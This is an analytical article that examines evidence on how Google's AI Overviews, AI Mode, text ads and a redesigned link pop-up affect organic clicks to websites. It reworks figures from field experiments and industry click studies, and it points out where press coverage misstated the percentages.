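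### Why removing AI Overviews raises clicks by more than 40%

Agarwal and Sen released their first draft in April 2026 and revised it in June, which changed some figures slightly. These are the June results for searches that triggered an AI Overview:

| | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outbound organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches | 73% | 54% |

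The first row covers clicks on unpaid links to other websites anywhere on the results page. A search with no such clicks counts as zero-click, even if the user clicked an ad.

For every 100 such searches, people made 62 clicks without the AI Overview and 37 with it. The AI Overview reduced clicks to websites by 25, or about 40% (the researchers' exact figure is 39.8%). Removing it would add the same 25 clicks to a smaller starting number, 37, so the percentage rise would be larger, at about two-thirds.

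Some of the coverage got this wrong. Karooya, which sells software for managing Google ads, wrote that hiding AI Overviews "increased organic clicks by 39.8%", but the figures in the table just below, 0.37 and 0.62, show a rise of about two-thirds. The marketing agency Elevarus also called the change "a 39.8 percent lift". A site that now gets 3,700 visits from these searches would expect about 5,200 using that percentage, but 6,200 based on the experiment's results. Karooya made the same mistake with zero-click searches, which it said fell by 34.5%. They rose by about that much when people saw an AI Overview, but hiding it cut them by only 26%. Exposure Ninja overstated the rise in clicks as 88%, a figure that applies only to AI Overviews at the top of the page.

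Clicks fell almost entirely because more searches ended without a click. Searches with at least one click averaged about 1.4 clicks in both groups.

The 40% also applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were 41% of the total. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026), an article on an SEO software company's blog, calculated that losing 0.25 clicks on each of these searches means losing about 0.10 clicks per search overall. Without AI Overviews, the overall average would have been about 0.63 clicks per search, so websites lost roughly 16% of their clicks from all searches.

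Agarwal and Sen found no sign that AI Overviews led people to search more, although Google says that people now do. In the April draft, people with AI Overviews made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, about five more than those without, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it were real, the extra searches would make up for only a small part of the loss. Two weeks is too short to rule out a slower change in habits.

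In October 2026, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan lowered their estimate of Wikipedia's loss from AI Overviews from about 15% to about 5%. In the new version, they count visits from search engines instead of all page views, and compare English articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly had no AI Overviews in 2024. They suggest several reasons why Agarwal and Sen found a larger effect. Wikipedia may lose less than other sites, people who volunteer for a browser study may be unusually active and knowledgeable, and the two studies covered different periods and searches.

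Part of the gap arises because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole 5% loss came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%, not far below the experiment's 16%. That estimate is probably too high, since some other countries got AI Overviews in August 2024, but it suggests that the two studies' results differ less than "5%" and "40%" imply.

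### Which clicks disappeared

More than 87% of the AI Overviews appeared at the top of the page, above every organic result. Hiding these raised clicks by 88%, while hiding AI Overviews further down made no measurable difference. The first organic result gained the most when the top AI Overviews were hidden, rising from 0.12 to 0.23 clicks per search, according to the April draft. The second and third results gained less, and lower results gained even less.

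The researchers also sorted searches into informational (people want to learn something), navigational (they want a particular website) and transactional (they want to buy or do something). Hiding AI Overviews added 0.26 clicks to the average informational search. It had no measurable effect on the other two kinds, but AI Overviews rarely appeared there, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. Going by the published shares, over nine in ten AI Overviews appeared on informational searches, so sites that explain things have much more at stake than sites people look up by name.

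Clicks on ads stayed at about 0.02 per search with or without the AI Overview, so the missing organic clicks did not go to advertisers. With so few ad clicks, though, the researchers could have missed a small shift.

Agarwal and Sen also tested Google's claim that the lost clicks were worth little. Liz Reid has said AI Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and quickly leaves. If so, the extra clicks in the group without AI Overviews should have included many short visits. In both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further activity, and about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results. The groups also did not differ measurably in time spent on the sites.

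This is a fairly strong test, because the extra clicks made up 40% of all clicks in the group without AI Overviews. If 40% of those extra visits had ended within ten seconds, the share for the whole group would have been about 27% instead of 18%. The experiment could have missed a small difference in quality, and the extension couldn't track whether people bought anything or subscribed later. But the results don't fit the idea that AI Overviews mostly remove worthless visits.

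### The group sent to AI Mode

The February redesign also applied to AI Mode, for which the experiment provides only a rough baseline. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outbound clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for the control group across all its searches. They also rated their overall satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale.

Many people in this group quit. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google to show plain web links. Those who stayed were probably the most tolerant, so the average user might have given even lower ratings. Agarwal and Sen therefore call these results exploratory.

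The click figures have two further problems. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search, so the figure per question may be even lower than 0.36. The extension also sent people to AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach their bank's website. People who open AI Mode by choice probably do so for questions that suit it, so the drop from 0.53 to 0.36 is a poor guide to how their clicking changes.

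### Satisfied readers or buried results

The 40% loss could have two different causes, which lead to different forecasts for the pop-up. People may get what they need from the AI Overview and have no reason to visit a website. Or the AI Overview may mainly push the organic results down to where fewer people look. In that case, many users would still open a page if they saw a good link, and they might click a clearer link inside the AI Overview.

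In the satisfaction survey, people in both groups rated their overall satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a research summary published by Agarwal's business school, concludes that users "were content with the answers on Google's own page". But people who had no AI Overviews and visited more websites were equally content, so the survey doesn't settle whether users preferred Google's answers to visiting websites.

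The headline of Radsch (2026), *No Cure Without Evidence?*, goes too far in the other direction by claiming that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing". Agarwal told Seufert that people may enjoy a slight convenience during a search and not remember it when they answer a survey two weeks later. Someone who gets an answer in ten seconds instead of a minute might still give Google a 4. The low scores for AI Mode show that the survey could detect a big difference, but it could have missed a small one. "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience", a second experiment that Lazuk (2026) covers in *Examining New Research*, seems to agree with the first on both points.

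The results on position seem to favour displacement, because a summary that answers the question should do so wherever it appears, but other explanations are possible. People who start at the top may have clicked a result before they reach a summary lower down. Google also decides where the summary goes, and may put it lower when people are likely to want a website anyway. The April draft fits this second explanation, since people made 0.68 clicks per search with the AI Overview in place when it was lower on the page, about twice as many as when it was at the top. Separating the effect of position from that of the search itself would require moving the same summary up and down at random.

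Other results suggest that people read the summaries and rely on them. In the April draft, hiding AI Overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search for people who said they were comfortable with AI tools, but only 0.15 for everyone else. If the summaries reduced clicks only by pushing the results down, hiding them should have affected both groups about equally. People with AI Overviews also didn't search noticeably more, which they might have done if the summaries hadn't answered their questions. But some may have given up without finding an answer.

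Agarwal's own explanation combines the two causes. People look first at whatever is at the top. If a summary there answers their question, they stop, and if there is no summary, they are just as happy to visit a website. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence. Someone who wants the date the Berlin Wall fell will happily take it from the AI Overview or an encyclopedia, whichever comes first. The sceptics are right that this person no longer needs a link after reading the AI Overview, but the encyclopedia could have got the visit if the overview had not been there.

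It also means that getting users to click is difficult even with clearer links. Users see the summary before they hover over an icon to reveal a source, and by then the summary may have answered their question.

The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the AI Overview's answer from the effect of pushing the results down the page, because the extension removed the answer and moved the results up at the same time. A follow-up could show some people an empty box as tall as the AI Overview. If they clicked as often as people who saw no box, the lower position of the results would explain little of the loss in clicks.

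Google changed the page again on 28 August 2026, when AI Overviews for some searches began opening in full without a click on "Show more", according to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*. The article calls the 40% loss a minimum for this new design. That is plausible because people see more of the answer and have to scroll further to reach the results, but nobody has yet run an experiment on the new design.

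### How many clicks better links would have to win back

The experiment's results can be used to estimate how much the pop-up would have to increase clicks to undo the loss, but the estimate also requires knowing how many of the 37 clicks per 100 searches went to cited pages. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Agarwal and Sen wrote that links inside AI Overviews generated "about 8% of all clicks". Sen said 7 or 8% in the podcast. It's unclear from either source which clicks the total includes, and the figure isn't in the April draft.

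The draft's click count includes outbound clicks from anywhere on the results page, so clicks on cited pages should be among the 37. If the 8% is a share of those 37 clicks, cited pages got about 3 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview. They would need about 28, roughly nine times as many, to make up for the 25 missing clicks.

The 8% could instead refer to all the control group's outbound clicks, including those from searches with no AI Overview. Cited pages would then have got about 10 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview, and would need 35, or about 3.4 times as many. The table shows how much of the loss a given rise would recover under each assumption:

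| Change in clicks on cited pages | If they were 8% of clicks on searches with an AI Overview | If they were 8% of clicks on all searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up by a fifth | 2% of the loss | 8% |
| Doubled | 12% | 41% |
| Tripled | 24% | 83% |
| Rise needed to recover everything | about 9 times | about 3.4 times |

The first assumption seems more likely, because Pew found about one click on a cited source per 100 visits, which is closer to three than to ten. Sen described the 7 or 8% as higher than Pew's result, but it is a share of clicks, while Pew's 1% is a share of visits. As a share of clicks, Pew's figure is about one in nine, or 11%, so the two studies are fairly close.

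Clicks on cited pages would have to rise ninefold to make up the loss, which would be extraordinary. In He and Liu's second experiment, the best display led people to open and read sources less than four times as often as the worst. Tripling the clicks would still leave three-quarters of the loss.

These estimates also favor the pop-up, because they count every extra click on a cited page as a gain, even if it would otherwise have gone to an organic result. And even if total clicks fully recovered, not every site would regain its old traffic. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* mentions a study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of 55,393 searches, in which nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear among the results on the page. If the site in the first organic result lost clicks, the recovered ones could therefore go to a competitor.

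In ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen still list making source links "substantially more prominent" among the changes that might preserve traffic. When Seufert asked whether a different design could keep the benefits of AI search without taking visits from publishers, Agarwal mentioned Google's recent work on links and said its effect was not yet known.

Some sites have much more traffic at stake than the average suggests. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported on a site that opted out of Google's AI features to see how much traffic they had been sending. If the 21% estimate is right, doubling the site's clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode would raise its total clicks from Google by about a fifth, provided its other clicks stayed the same.

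## Text ads and the share of clicks left to organic results

Better links in AI Overviews can only recover clicks that were lost to AI Overviews. On the day Google released the pop-up, Search Engine Journal's *Google Text Ad Click Share Rises Sharply In Some Verticals* covered a study that pointed to text ads as the cause of much of the loss in organic clicks. In four groups of searches, text ads had gained a large part of the click share that organic results had lost over the previous year.

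The SEO consultant Aleyda Solis had published the study, *Search Isn't Just Turning to AI, it's being Re-Monetized* (2026), three days earlier. It compared January 2025 with January 2026 for about 16,000 US search queries. Using the same month in both years keeps the Christmas shopping season from distorting the comparison. The queries were the top 5,000 each for headphones, jeans and online games, and the top 956 for greeting cards. The figures are estimates by Similarweb, a company that infers website traffic from the browsing records of a sample of people.

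| January 2025 → January 2026 | Headphones | Jeans | Greeting cards | Online games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organic results, share of clicks | 73% → 50% | 73% → 56% | 88% → 75% | 95% → 84% |
| Text ads | 3% → 16% | 7% → 16% | 9% → 16% | 3% → 13% |
| Product listing ads | 13% → 20% | 11% → 18% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 0% |
| Other unpaid features | 11% → 14% | 9% → 10% | 2% → 6% | 2% → 3% |
| Zero-click searches | 63% → 63% | 65% → 61% | 51% → 53% | 43% → 50% |
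| Results pages with an AI Overview | 2% → 33% | 2% → 12% | 1% → 22% | 0.4% → 30% |

The "other unpaid features" include blocks of videos or images. In every category, text ads gained more share than any other kind of listing, and their gain equalled more than half of the share that organic results lost. Solis therefore called them the "single biggest measurable driver" of the organic decline.

That is correct as a description of click share. But calling text ads a driver implies that they caused websites to lose visits, and click share alone can't show that.

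### From shares to clicks

Solis also gave the total clicks in each category, so multiplying each share by the total gives a rough count. The counts below are in thousands and come from rounded figures, so small differences mean little.

| Thousands of clicks, January 2025 → January 2026 | Headphones | Jeans | Greeting cards | Online games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All clicks | 2,500 → 1,800 | 5,500 → 4,300 | 178 → 200 | 2,000 → 2,200 |
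| Organic results | 1,830 → 900 | 4,020 → 2,410 | 157 → 150 | 1,900 → 1,850 |
| Text ads | 80 → 290 | 390 → 690 | 16 → 32 | 60 → 290 |
| Product listing ads | 330 → 360 | 610 → 770 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| Other unpaid features | 280 → 250 | 500 → 430 | 4 → 12 | 40 → 70 |
| Change in organic clicks | −930 | −1,610 | −7 | −50 |
| Change in all ad clicks | +250 | +470 | +20 | +230 |

Organic results for headphones lost about 930,000 clicks, half their total, while text ads and product listing ads together gained about 250,000. Even if all of those gained clicks would otherwise have gone to organic results, ads would explain only 27% of the loss. The same calculation gives 29% for jeans.

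Most of the remaining clicks that organic results lost did not move to other results. Total clicks fell by 28% in headphones and 22% in jeans. Even if organic results had kept their 73% share in both categories, they would have lost more than half as many clicks as they did. The study therefore measured an overall fall in clicks that was bigger than the rise of text ads.

To explain the whole loss of organic clicks, each extra ad click would have had to replace nearly four organic clicks for headphones and more than three for jeans. That seems like too many, even if one ad click may replace several organic clicks, as someone defending Solis's claim could argue. For example, a shopper who finds the right headphones through the first ad doesn't need to open three reviews.

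Share can be misleading because it can rise while clicks fall. In headphones, the "other unpaid features" lost about 20,000 clicks, but their share rose from 11% to 14% because organic results lost clicks faster.

In the other two categories, by contrast, organic results lost very few clicks. In online games, they lost about 50,000 clicks out of 1.9 million, and because of rounding the true change could be zero. Text ads gained about 230,000. In greeting cards, organic results lost about 7,000 clicks and ads gained about 20,000. Ads could account for the entire organic loss in both categories. An online games site that saw only the 11-point fall in organic click share might mistake it for a large drop in traffic across the category.

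Total clicks grew in both greeting cards and online games, although Search Engine Journal wrote that they grew only in greeting cards. The mistake matters because the share figures and the click figures differ most in these two categories.

Across all four categories, organic results lost about 2.6 million clicks and text ads gained about 760,000, or 29% of the organic loss. Jeans dominate these totals, so the 29% shouldn't be taken as an average for Google.

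### Why total clicks fell

The study can't explain the drop in clicks for headphones and jeans. The zero-click rate for headphones was 63% in both years, so the same proportion of searches led to a click. Either people made fewer of these searches, or those who clicked opened fewer links.

Part of the drop might come from how the queries were chosen. Solis doesn't say whether the 5,000 queries were the same in both years. If the list came from January 2025, it would include headphone models that were new then but that fewer people searched for a year later. Clicks on those queries would have fallen even if Google had changed nothing.

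Searches for online games rose from 1.8 million to 3.3 million, while clicks rose only from 2.0 million to 2.2 million, so clicks per search fell by 40%. Solis suggests that more searches are ending without a click, but the rise in the zero-click rate from 43% to 50% would by itself reduce clicks per search by only about 12%. People who click may be opening fewer links each, or Similarweb's estimates of searches and clicks may not be comparable. If the estimates are right, organic results would have received about 3.5 million clicks at their 2025 rate per search, 1.6 million more than they got. That shortfall is far larger than the number of clicks text ads gained.

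### A check against the lists of top sites

The study also lists the sites that got the most paid clicks in each category, and these lists cast doubt on some of the growth in text ads.

In January 2025 the gaming site Poki received 56,000 paid clicks, 47% of all paid clicks in online games. That puts the total at about 119,000, twice the 60,000 that the click shares imply. A year later, Poki's 84,000 paid clicks were 32% of the total, which puts it at about 260,000, fairly close to the 290,000 in the table above. Paid clicks in online games therefore probably slightly more than doubled over the year, rather than increasing nearly fivefold.

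In greeting cards, the two leading advertisers had 17,800 paid clicks in January 2025. That equals the whole category's total according to the click shares, yet Solis lists other sites with hundreds or thousands of clicks. The top ten together had at least 26,000 paid clicks that month and about 22,000 a year later. Paid clicks on greeting cards may therefore have fallen, unless smaller advertisers made up the difference, whereas the click shares suggest that they doubled.

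The lists for headphones and jeans don't conflict with the click shares in this way, so the evidence that ad clicks grew is stronger for these two categories. But ads can explain only a small part of their organic loss.

### What the study can say about AI Overviews

Solis noted that the data measure how often AI Overviews appeared, not how many clicks they took or prevented. Text ads are therefore the biggest driver only among the factors the study could measure, which did not include the effect of AI Overviews on clicks, the obvious alternative explanation. Search Engine Roundtable overlooked this when it wrote in *Data* (2026) that the new figures showed AI Overviews causing a huge decline in organic clicks.

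The growth of AI Overviews doesn't closely match the losses in organic clicks. AI Overviews spread almost as much in online games as in headphones, but organic clicks fell by about 3% for online games and 51% for headphones. Jeans had the smallest increase in AI Overviews but lost 40% of their organic clicks. However, four categories are too few to find a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

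The zero-click rates are more useful. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, zero-click searches were 19 percentage points more common when an AI Overview appeared. If the effect were the same here, the spread of AI Overviews should have raised the zero-click rate by nearly 6 points in headphones and online games, 4 in greeting cards and 2 in jeans. The rate actually rose 7 points in online games and 2 in greeting cards, didn't change in headphones, and fell 4 points in jeans. Online games fit the prediction, but the product categories mostly don't. This may be because people who want to buy something still need to visit a shop after reading a summary. The experiment also found no measurable effect on such searches.

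Click patterns across Google as a whole are less stable than in these categories. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) describes an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which also used Similarweb data. The share of searches that ended without a click rose from about 60% in 2024 to 68% in the first four months of 2026. It had already risen from 49% in 2019, years before AI Overviews, so Google's older answer boxes also contributed to the increase.

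### The argument that search is being "re-monetized"

Solis argues more broadly that Google search is being "re-monetized", meaning that websites increasingly have to pay for visitors they used to get free. The newsletter SEOFOMO (2026) claims that organic clicks are being "reallocated" across the results page, with a large share going to ads.

Solis describes a cycle in which a company loses organic clicks and buys ads to replace them. Those ads take more clicks from organic results, so other companies start buying ads too. Bose fits this account, as its organic clicks from headphone searches fell from 98,000 to 47,000 while its paid clicks rose from 56,000 to 84,000. The gaming site CrazyGames lost 63,000 organic clicks and gained about 27,000 paid ones.

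Other companies reacted differently. The greeting card site Blue Mountain lost 41% of its organic clicks and dropped out of the top ten for paid clicks. Best Buy's organic and paid clicks for headphones both fell. Gap more than doubled its paid clicks for jeans and entered the organic top ten.

Another possible explanation is that some sites cut back on ads, and many people who had clicked those ads clicked the sites' unpaid links instead. This seems to have happened at two sites. The card company Jacquie Lawson had about 14,000 organic and 8,700 paid clicks in January 2025. A year later it had 21,000 organic and fewer than 1,000 paid clicks, so the total hardly changed. Playhop, a gaming site, went from 71,000 organic and 27,000 paid clicks to 99,000 and 5,400, again with almost the same total. Someone who searches for a company by name will probably end up on its site whether or not it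 advertises.

If that is common, some of the clicks that shifted from organic results to ads still go to the same sites, which now pay Google for them. This supports Solis's argument about money better than it supports the claim that text ads took websites' traffic. But the evidence is anecdotal and comes from only two sites, whose rankings may have improved for other reasons.

It is also unclear whether ad clicks grew because Google is adding ad placements or because advertisers are bidding harder for the existing ones. Search Engine Journal was right to say that nobody outside Google knows. Barry Schwartz concluded in Search Engine Roundtable that Google wants businesses to shift their spending to ads, or "at least, that is what the data seems to imply." Search Engine Land's *Paid search click share doubles as organic clicks fall* went further and told readers they were competing with Google's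 "aggressive expansion of paid search real estate". But Solis didn't count how many ads appeared on each page or how much space they took up.

### What advertisers' data add

Search Engine Journal supported the study with figures from Tinuiti, a marketing agency that manages over $4 billion a year in ad spending. In the last quarter of 2025, its clients' clicks on Google text ads rose 9% from a year earlier, the fastest growth in 19 quarters.

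That supports the direction of Solis's findings but not their size. In Solis's data, text-ad clicks rose by about 80% in jeans and almost quadrupled in headphones. Tinuiti compares the same clients from year to year, so it misses clicks that go to new advertisers. Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q4 2025* also warns that its figures don't represent every advertiser. Even so, if text-ad clicks had grown this fast across Google, a large agency's clients would surely have seen growth of more than 9%. Solis's four categories are probably unusual, or Similarweb's estimates overstate the change.

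Tinuiti's clients also saw their click-through rates fall while Google showed their ads more often, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search ad clicks hit five-year high as Q4 spend rises 13%*. Total clicks grew because the increase in ads shown outweighed the drop in click-through rate. More searches or more ads per page could produce this result.

Amazon stopped bidding for most product listing ads on Google in the US in late July 2025. Search Engine Land's *Google Search rebounds as Amazon steps back* (2025) reported that other retailers quickly filled the gap, so some of the extra clicks for Tinuiti's clients came from Amazon's ads rather than from organic results.

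Amazon's withdrawal may also have affected Solis's figures. In January 2026 Amazon was still the leading paid site for headphones, with 90,000 clicks. If it had no product listing ads by then, those clicks came from text ads and made up almost a third of the category's text-ad clicks. Some of them may have replaced clicks on Amazon's product listing ads.

Ad clicks continued to grow after the pop-up arrived. Clicks on all Google search ads rose 14% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tinuiti data reported by Search Engine Journal. In the second quarter, spending rose nearly 14% and the average price of a click rose 1%, which implies about 13% more clicks. Search Engine Journal cautioned that paid clicks growing while organic clicks decline doesn't establish that people moved directly from one to the other. Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q3 2026* (2026) found that spending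 on Google search grew at roughly the same rate in the third quarter.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes a broader figure for paid clicks, which covers the whole world and includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store. Paid clicks rose by 6% in 2025, according to Alphabet's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, and by 13% in the first half of 2026, according to its quarterly filing (Alphabet, 2026). Growth then slowed to 8% in the third quarter, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

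Alphabet's ad-click figures can't show whether ads are still gaining click share, because the company doesn't publish organic clicks. They also don't show whether people click ads more often per search. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives no figure for search growth, only Sundar Pichai's statement that searches were growing at the fastest rate in five years. If searches grew by more than the 8% rise in ad clicks, ad clicks per search fell.

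Some people in advertising think AI Overviews are hurting ads too. Optmyzr's *The State of Google Ads Q2 2026 Benchmark Report* (2026), based on more than 20,000 advertising accounts, concluded that AI Overviews leave less room for ads and that advertisers pay more per click as a result. Adegbola (2026), in *AI Overviews may be affecting Shopping ad CTR and impressions*, reported that AI Overviews may be reducing how often product listing ads appear, with clicks concentrated among people who are closer to buying. But PPC Land reported in July that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, called ad income from searches with AI Overviews "encouraging", even as the feature spread to more commercial searches.

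### How ads can gain share when an AI Overview doesn't change ad clicks

Solis's results and those of the field experiment can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In the experiment, AI Overviews reduced organic clicks "without affecting sponsored clicks" (Agarwal, 2026).

One reason ads' share of clicks rose is that total clicks fell. In the experiment, ads got 2 of about 64 clicks per 100 searches (3%) without an AI Overview. With one, total clicks fell to about 39, and ads still got 2 (5%).

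AI Overviews reduce organic clicks too little to explain why the organic share of clicks on headphone searches fell from 73% to 50%. The share of those results pages with an AI Overview rose by about 30 percentage points over the year. If each AI Overview cut organic clicks by 40%, as in the experiment, organic clicks would have fallen by about 12%, and their share of all clicks would have fallen only to about 70%.

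The other reason is that the experiment compared people who used Google during the same few weeks, whereas Solis compared two years. Suppose people clicked 2 ads per 100 headphone searches in January 2025 and 5 in January 2026 because advertisers had raised their bids. An experiment in either month would correctly show that seeing an AI Overview doesn't change how many ads people click, since the same advertisers were bidding for both groups. But it wouldn't detect the increase from one year to the next.

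AI Overviews could even have caused that growth. If a retailer loses organic visits to them and responds by buying ads, everyone sees those ads, including people who use a browser extension to hide AI Overviews, so randomly assigning users can't reveal the change in advertisers' behavior. To measure that change, researchers would need to compare ad spending in markets that got AI Overviews at different times, much as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did with Wikipedia's readers.

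### News and product reviews

Solis chose categories in which companies have something to sell. Few advertisers would pay to appear beside a search about a council vote or an earthquake, so text ads are unlikely to have taken many clicks from news stories on such topics.

Many publishers do compete with advertisers in product reviews, though. In January 2025 the technology site CNET got 118,000 organic clicks from the headphone searches and the New York Times got 79,000. A year later neither was in the top ten. The ninth site had 31,000 clicks, so CNET had lost at least 74% of its clicks and the Times at least 61%.

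Bose can realistically buy ads to win back visitors, because it earns money when one of them buys headphones. A publisher earns much less from someone who reads a review, perhaps a small commission if the reader buys the product, so it can rarely outbid the manufacturers and shops whose products it reviews.

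## Google's claim of more engagement, and whether clicks rose

On 17 February, Google's Robby Stein wrote that testing had shown the new link design to be "more engaging, making it easier to get to great content across the web". Barry Schwartz quoted this in Search Engine Roundtable and added, "I'd love to see the data but you know..." In Search Engine Journal, Southern also quoted the phrase "more engaging" and wrote that the industry would have to measure over time whether publishers got more clicks. SEOFOMO's *This Week's SEO & AI Search News* (2026) linked to Southern's article with the comment "Let's see if this time it actually makes a difference".

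"More engaging" could mean that people hover over the links more, click through to cited pages more, or leave Google for other websites more. The invented figures below show how these differ across 1,000 desktop searches with an AI Overview, starting from roughly the click rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

| Per 1,000 searches | Old design | More hovers only | More clicks on cited pages | More clicks in total |
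| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hovers over link icons | 50 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Clicks on cited pages | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Clicks on other organic results | 340 | 340 | 325 | 340 |
| All organic clicks to websites | 370 | 370 | 370 | 385 |

Google could truthfully call the new design more engaging in all three cases, but websites as a group gain only in the last. The rest of Stein's sentence suggests that "more engaging" means more clicks, but a website can become easier to reach without more people visiting it.

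### What Google has said about clicks

Google had made claims about clicks before without giving figures. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs* traces them to May 2025, when executives at Google's annual event for advertisers called clicks from AI search "more highly qualified". When asked for evidence, a representative said the company had "no data to share".

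That August, Reid wrote that total organic clicks from Google had been "relatively stable" over the past year. Reid also wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks where the user doesn't quickly go back. Both statements would be true if Google sent 100 clicks in each year and the number followed by a quick return fell from 20 to 18.

Publishers' data looked much worse. Digital Content Next, a trade group, measured a median fall of 10% in a year among 19 of its members. Chartbeat, which tracks readership for news sites, found that over two years visits from search had dropped by 60% for small publishers and 22% for large ones. These figures don't necessarily contradict Reid, because total traffic can stay stable while newspapers lose heavily. Reid also wrote that traffic was moving between sites, with forums, videos and podcasts among those gaining.

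In October 2025, Reid told the Wall Street Journal that some of the clicks AI Overviews had replaced were "bounce clicks". Google had said in August that clicks hadn't fallen overall, but now it said that some had gone and were worth little. Both claims can be true only if other clicks replaced the lost ones. Agarwal and Sen later found no sign that the lost visits were especially short.

In July 2026, Google executive Nick Fox said that AI features in Search sent billions of clicks to websites every week. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, pointed out that nobody could check this claim. Even if it is right, it amounts to few clicks per user. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June, so 2 billion clicks a week would be less than one per user, and 9 billion would be fewer than four. Google also gave no figure for the weeks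 before the pop-up, so we can't tell from this number whether the new design increased clicks.

### A rebound that began in January

The most encouraging figures came in April 2026 from the marketing agency Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), which covers 53 brands, 5.47 million search queries and 2.43 billion organic impressions (an impression is one showing of a listing). For searches with an AI Overview, the organic click-through rate rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026), Schwartz wrote that Google "may be doing something right".

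The monthly figures rule out the pop-up as the main cause:

| Month | Organic click-through rate with an AI Overview | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 1.33% | 2.45% |
| December 2025 | 1.31% | 3.16% |
| January 2026 | 2.33% | 3.88% |
| February 2026 | 2.36% | 3.82% |

Almost all of the rise between December and February (1.02 of 1.05 points) came in January, before Google released the pop-up. Seer's forecast, which extended 2025's decline in a straight line, was already too low that month for both informational and transactional searches.

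The pop-up was live for only the last 12 days of February. If the rate had stayed at January's 2.33% until the release, and impressions were spread evenly over the month, those 12 days would have needed to average about 2.40% to produce February's figure. The pop-up therefore accounts for at most a tiny improvement, and the rate could easily have moved that much for other reasons.

Click-through rates also rose for searches without an AI Overview, which had no pop-ups, increasing by about a fifth from December to February. If the rate for searches with an AI Overview had risen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 1.6%. Whatever raised the rate for other searches could therefore explain roughly a quarter of the rebound, or more than 60% if the increases are compared in percentage points.

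Seer measured the click-through rate for the brands' unpaid listings on results pages that have an AI Overview, including listings for brands the summary doesn't cite. Some of the coverage also misread this figure. Goodwin, in *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*, called it the click-through rate "on Google's AI Overviews", which sounds like the rate for links inside the summary. The rate Seer measured could rise without any extra clicks on links in the pop-ups.

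Another limit of Seer's method is that it checked each search for an AI Overview only once, using the latest results page available, and applied the result to every earlier month. Some of the "AI Overview" searches in December may therefore not have had one. Schwartz noticed that an earlier Seer report had put the July 2025 rate at 0.57%, while the new one put it at 1.8%, and asked the agency to explain. A likely reason is that the earlier reports covered only a group of informational searches, while the new one added other kinds of search and more brands.

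The impression counts may also be wrong. Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console* reports that a logging error made the tool misreport impressions from 13 May 2025 until 27 April 2026. Google warned site owners that impressions might drop after the fix, which suggests that the tool had overcounted them and so understated click-through rates. According to Search Engine Land, Google corrected the error only for new data.

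Seer doesn't name the source of its impressions, but Search Console is the usual one. If Seer used it, the whole rebound falls within the period of faulty data. An error that shrank between December and January would have raised the click-through rate even if clicks hadn't increased.

### How a rate can halve while clicks stay flat

Seer's data from the previous autumn show why a click-through rate is a poor substitute for a count of clicks. These figures cover informational searches where the AI Overview cited the brand:

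| Month in 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 15.8 million | 399,000 | 2.52% |
| October | 33.1 million | 400,000 | 1.21% |
| November | 39.5 million | 302,000 | 0.76% |

In October the rate fell by more than half because impressions had doubled, but the brands got slightly more clicks than in September. Seer suggests that Google may have started citing the brands for more searches, though the logging error could also have contributed.

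In November, by contrast, clicks fell by a quarter while impressions rose by about a fifth, so the brands did lose visitors. October looks like the worse month only if you judge by the click-through rate, which fell by 52% in October and 37% in November.

The reverse could have happened in January. If impressions had dropped and clicks had stayed the same, the rate would have risen without any site gaining a visitor. Seer's tables for that winter give rates but not monthly clicks, so this remains possible.

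### Searches on desktop computers after the release

Data from Datos, which collects people's browsing records, fit the question better because they cover desktop computers and extend to March, the first full month with the pop-up. Smarty reported in *More Links Are Coming to AI Overviews* that the share of US searches ending without a click fell from 24.5% in December 2025 to 22.4% in March 2026, while the share leading to an organic click rose from 42.0% to 44.9%.

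Organic clicks rose by 2.9 per 100 searches between the end of December and the middle of March, as optimists had hoped, but seven of those eleven weeks came before the release. The rise also seems too large for a change in link design to explain. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 41% of searches had an AI Overview, and cited pages probably got about 3 clicks per 100 of those searches, or 1.2 per 100 searches overall. To produce the whole rise, the pop-up would have had to more than triple clicks on cited pages without taking any from other results.

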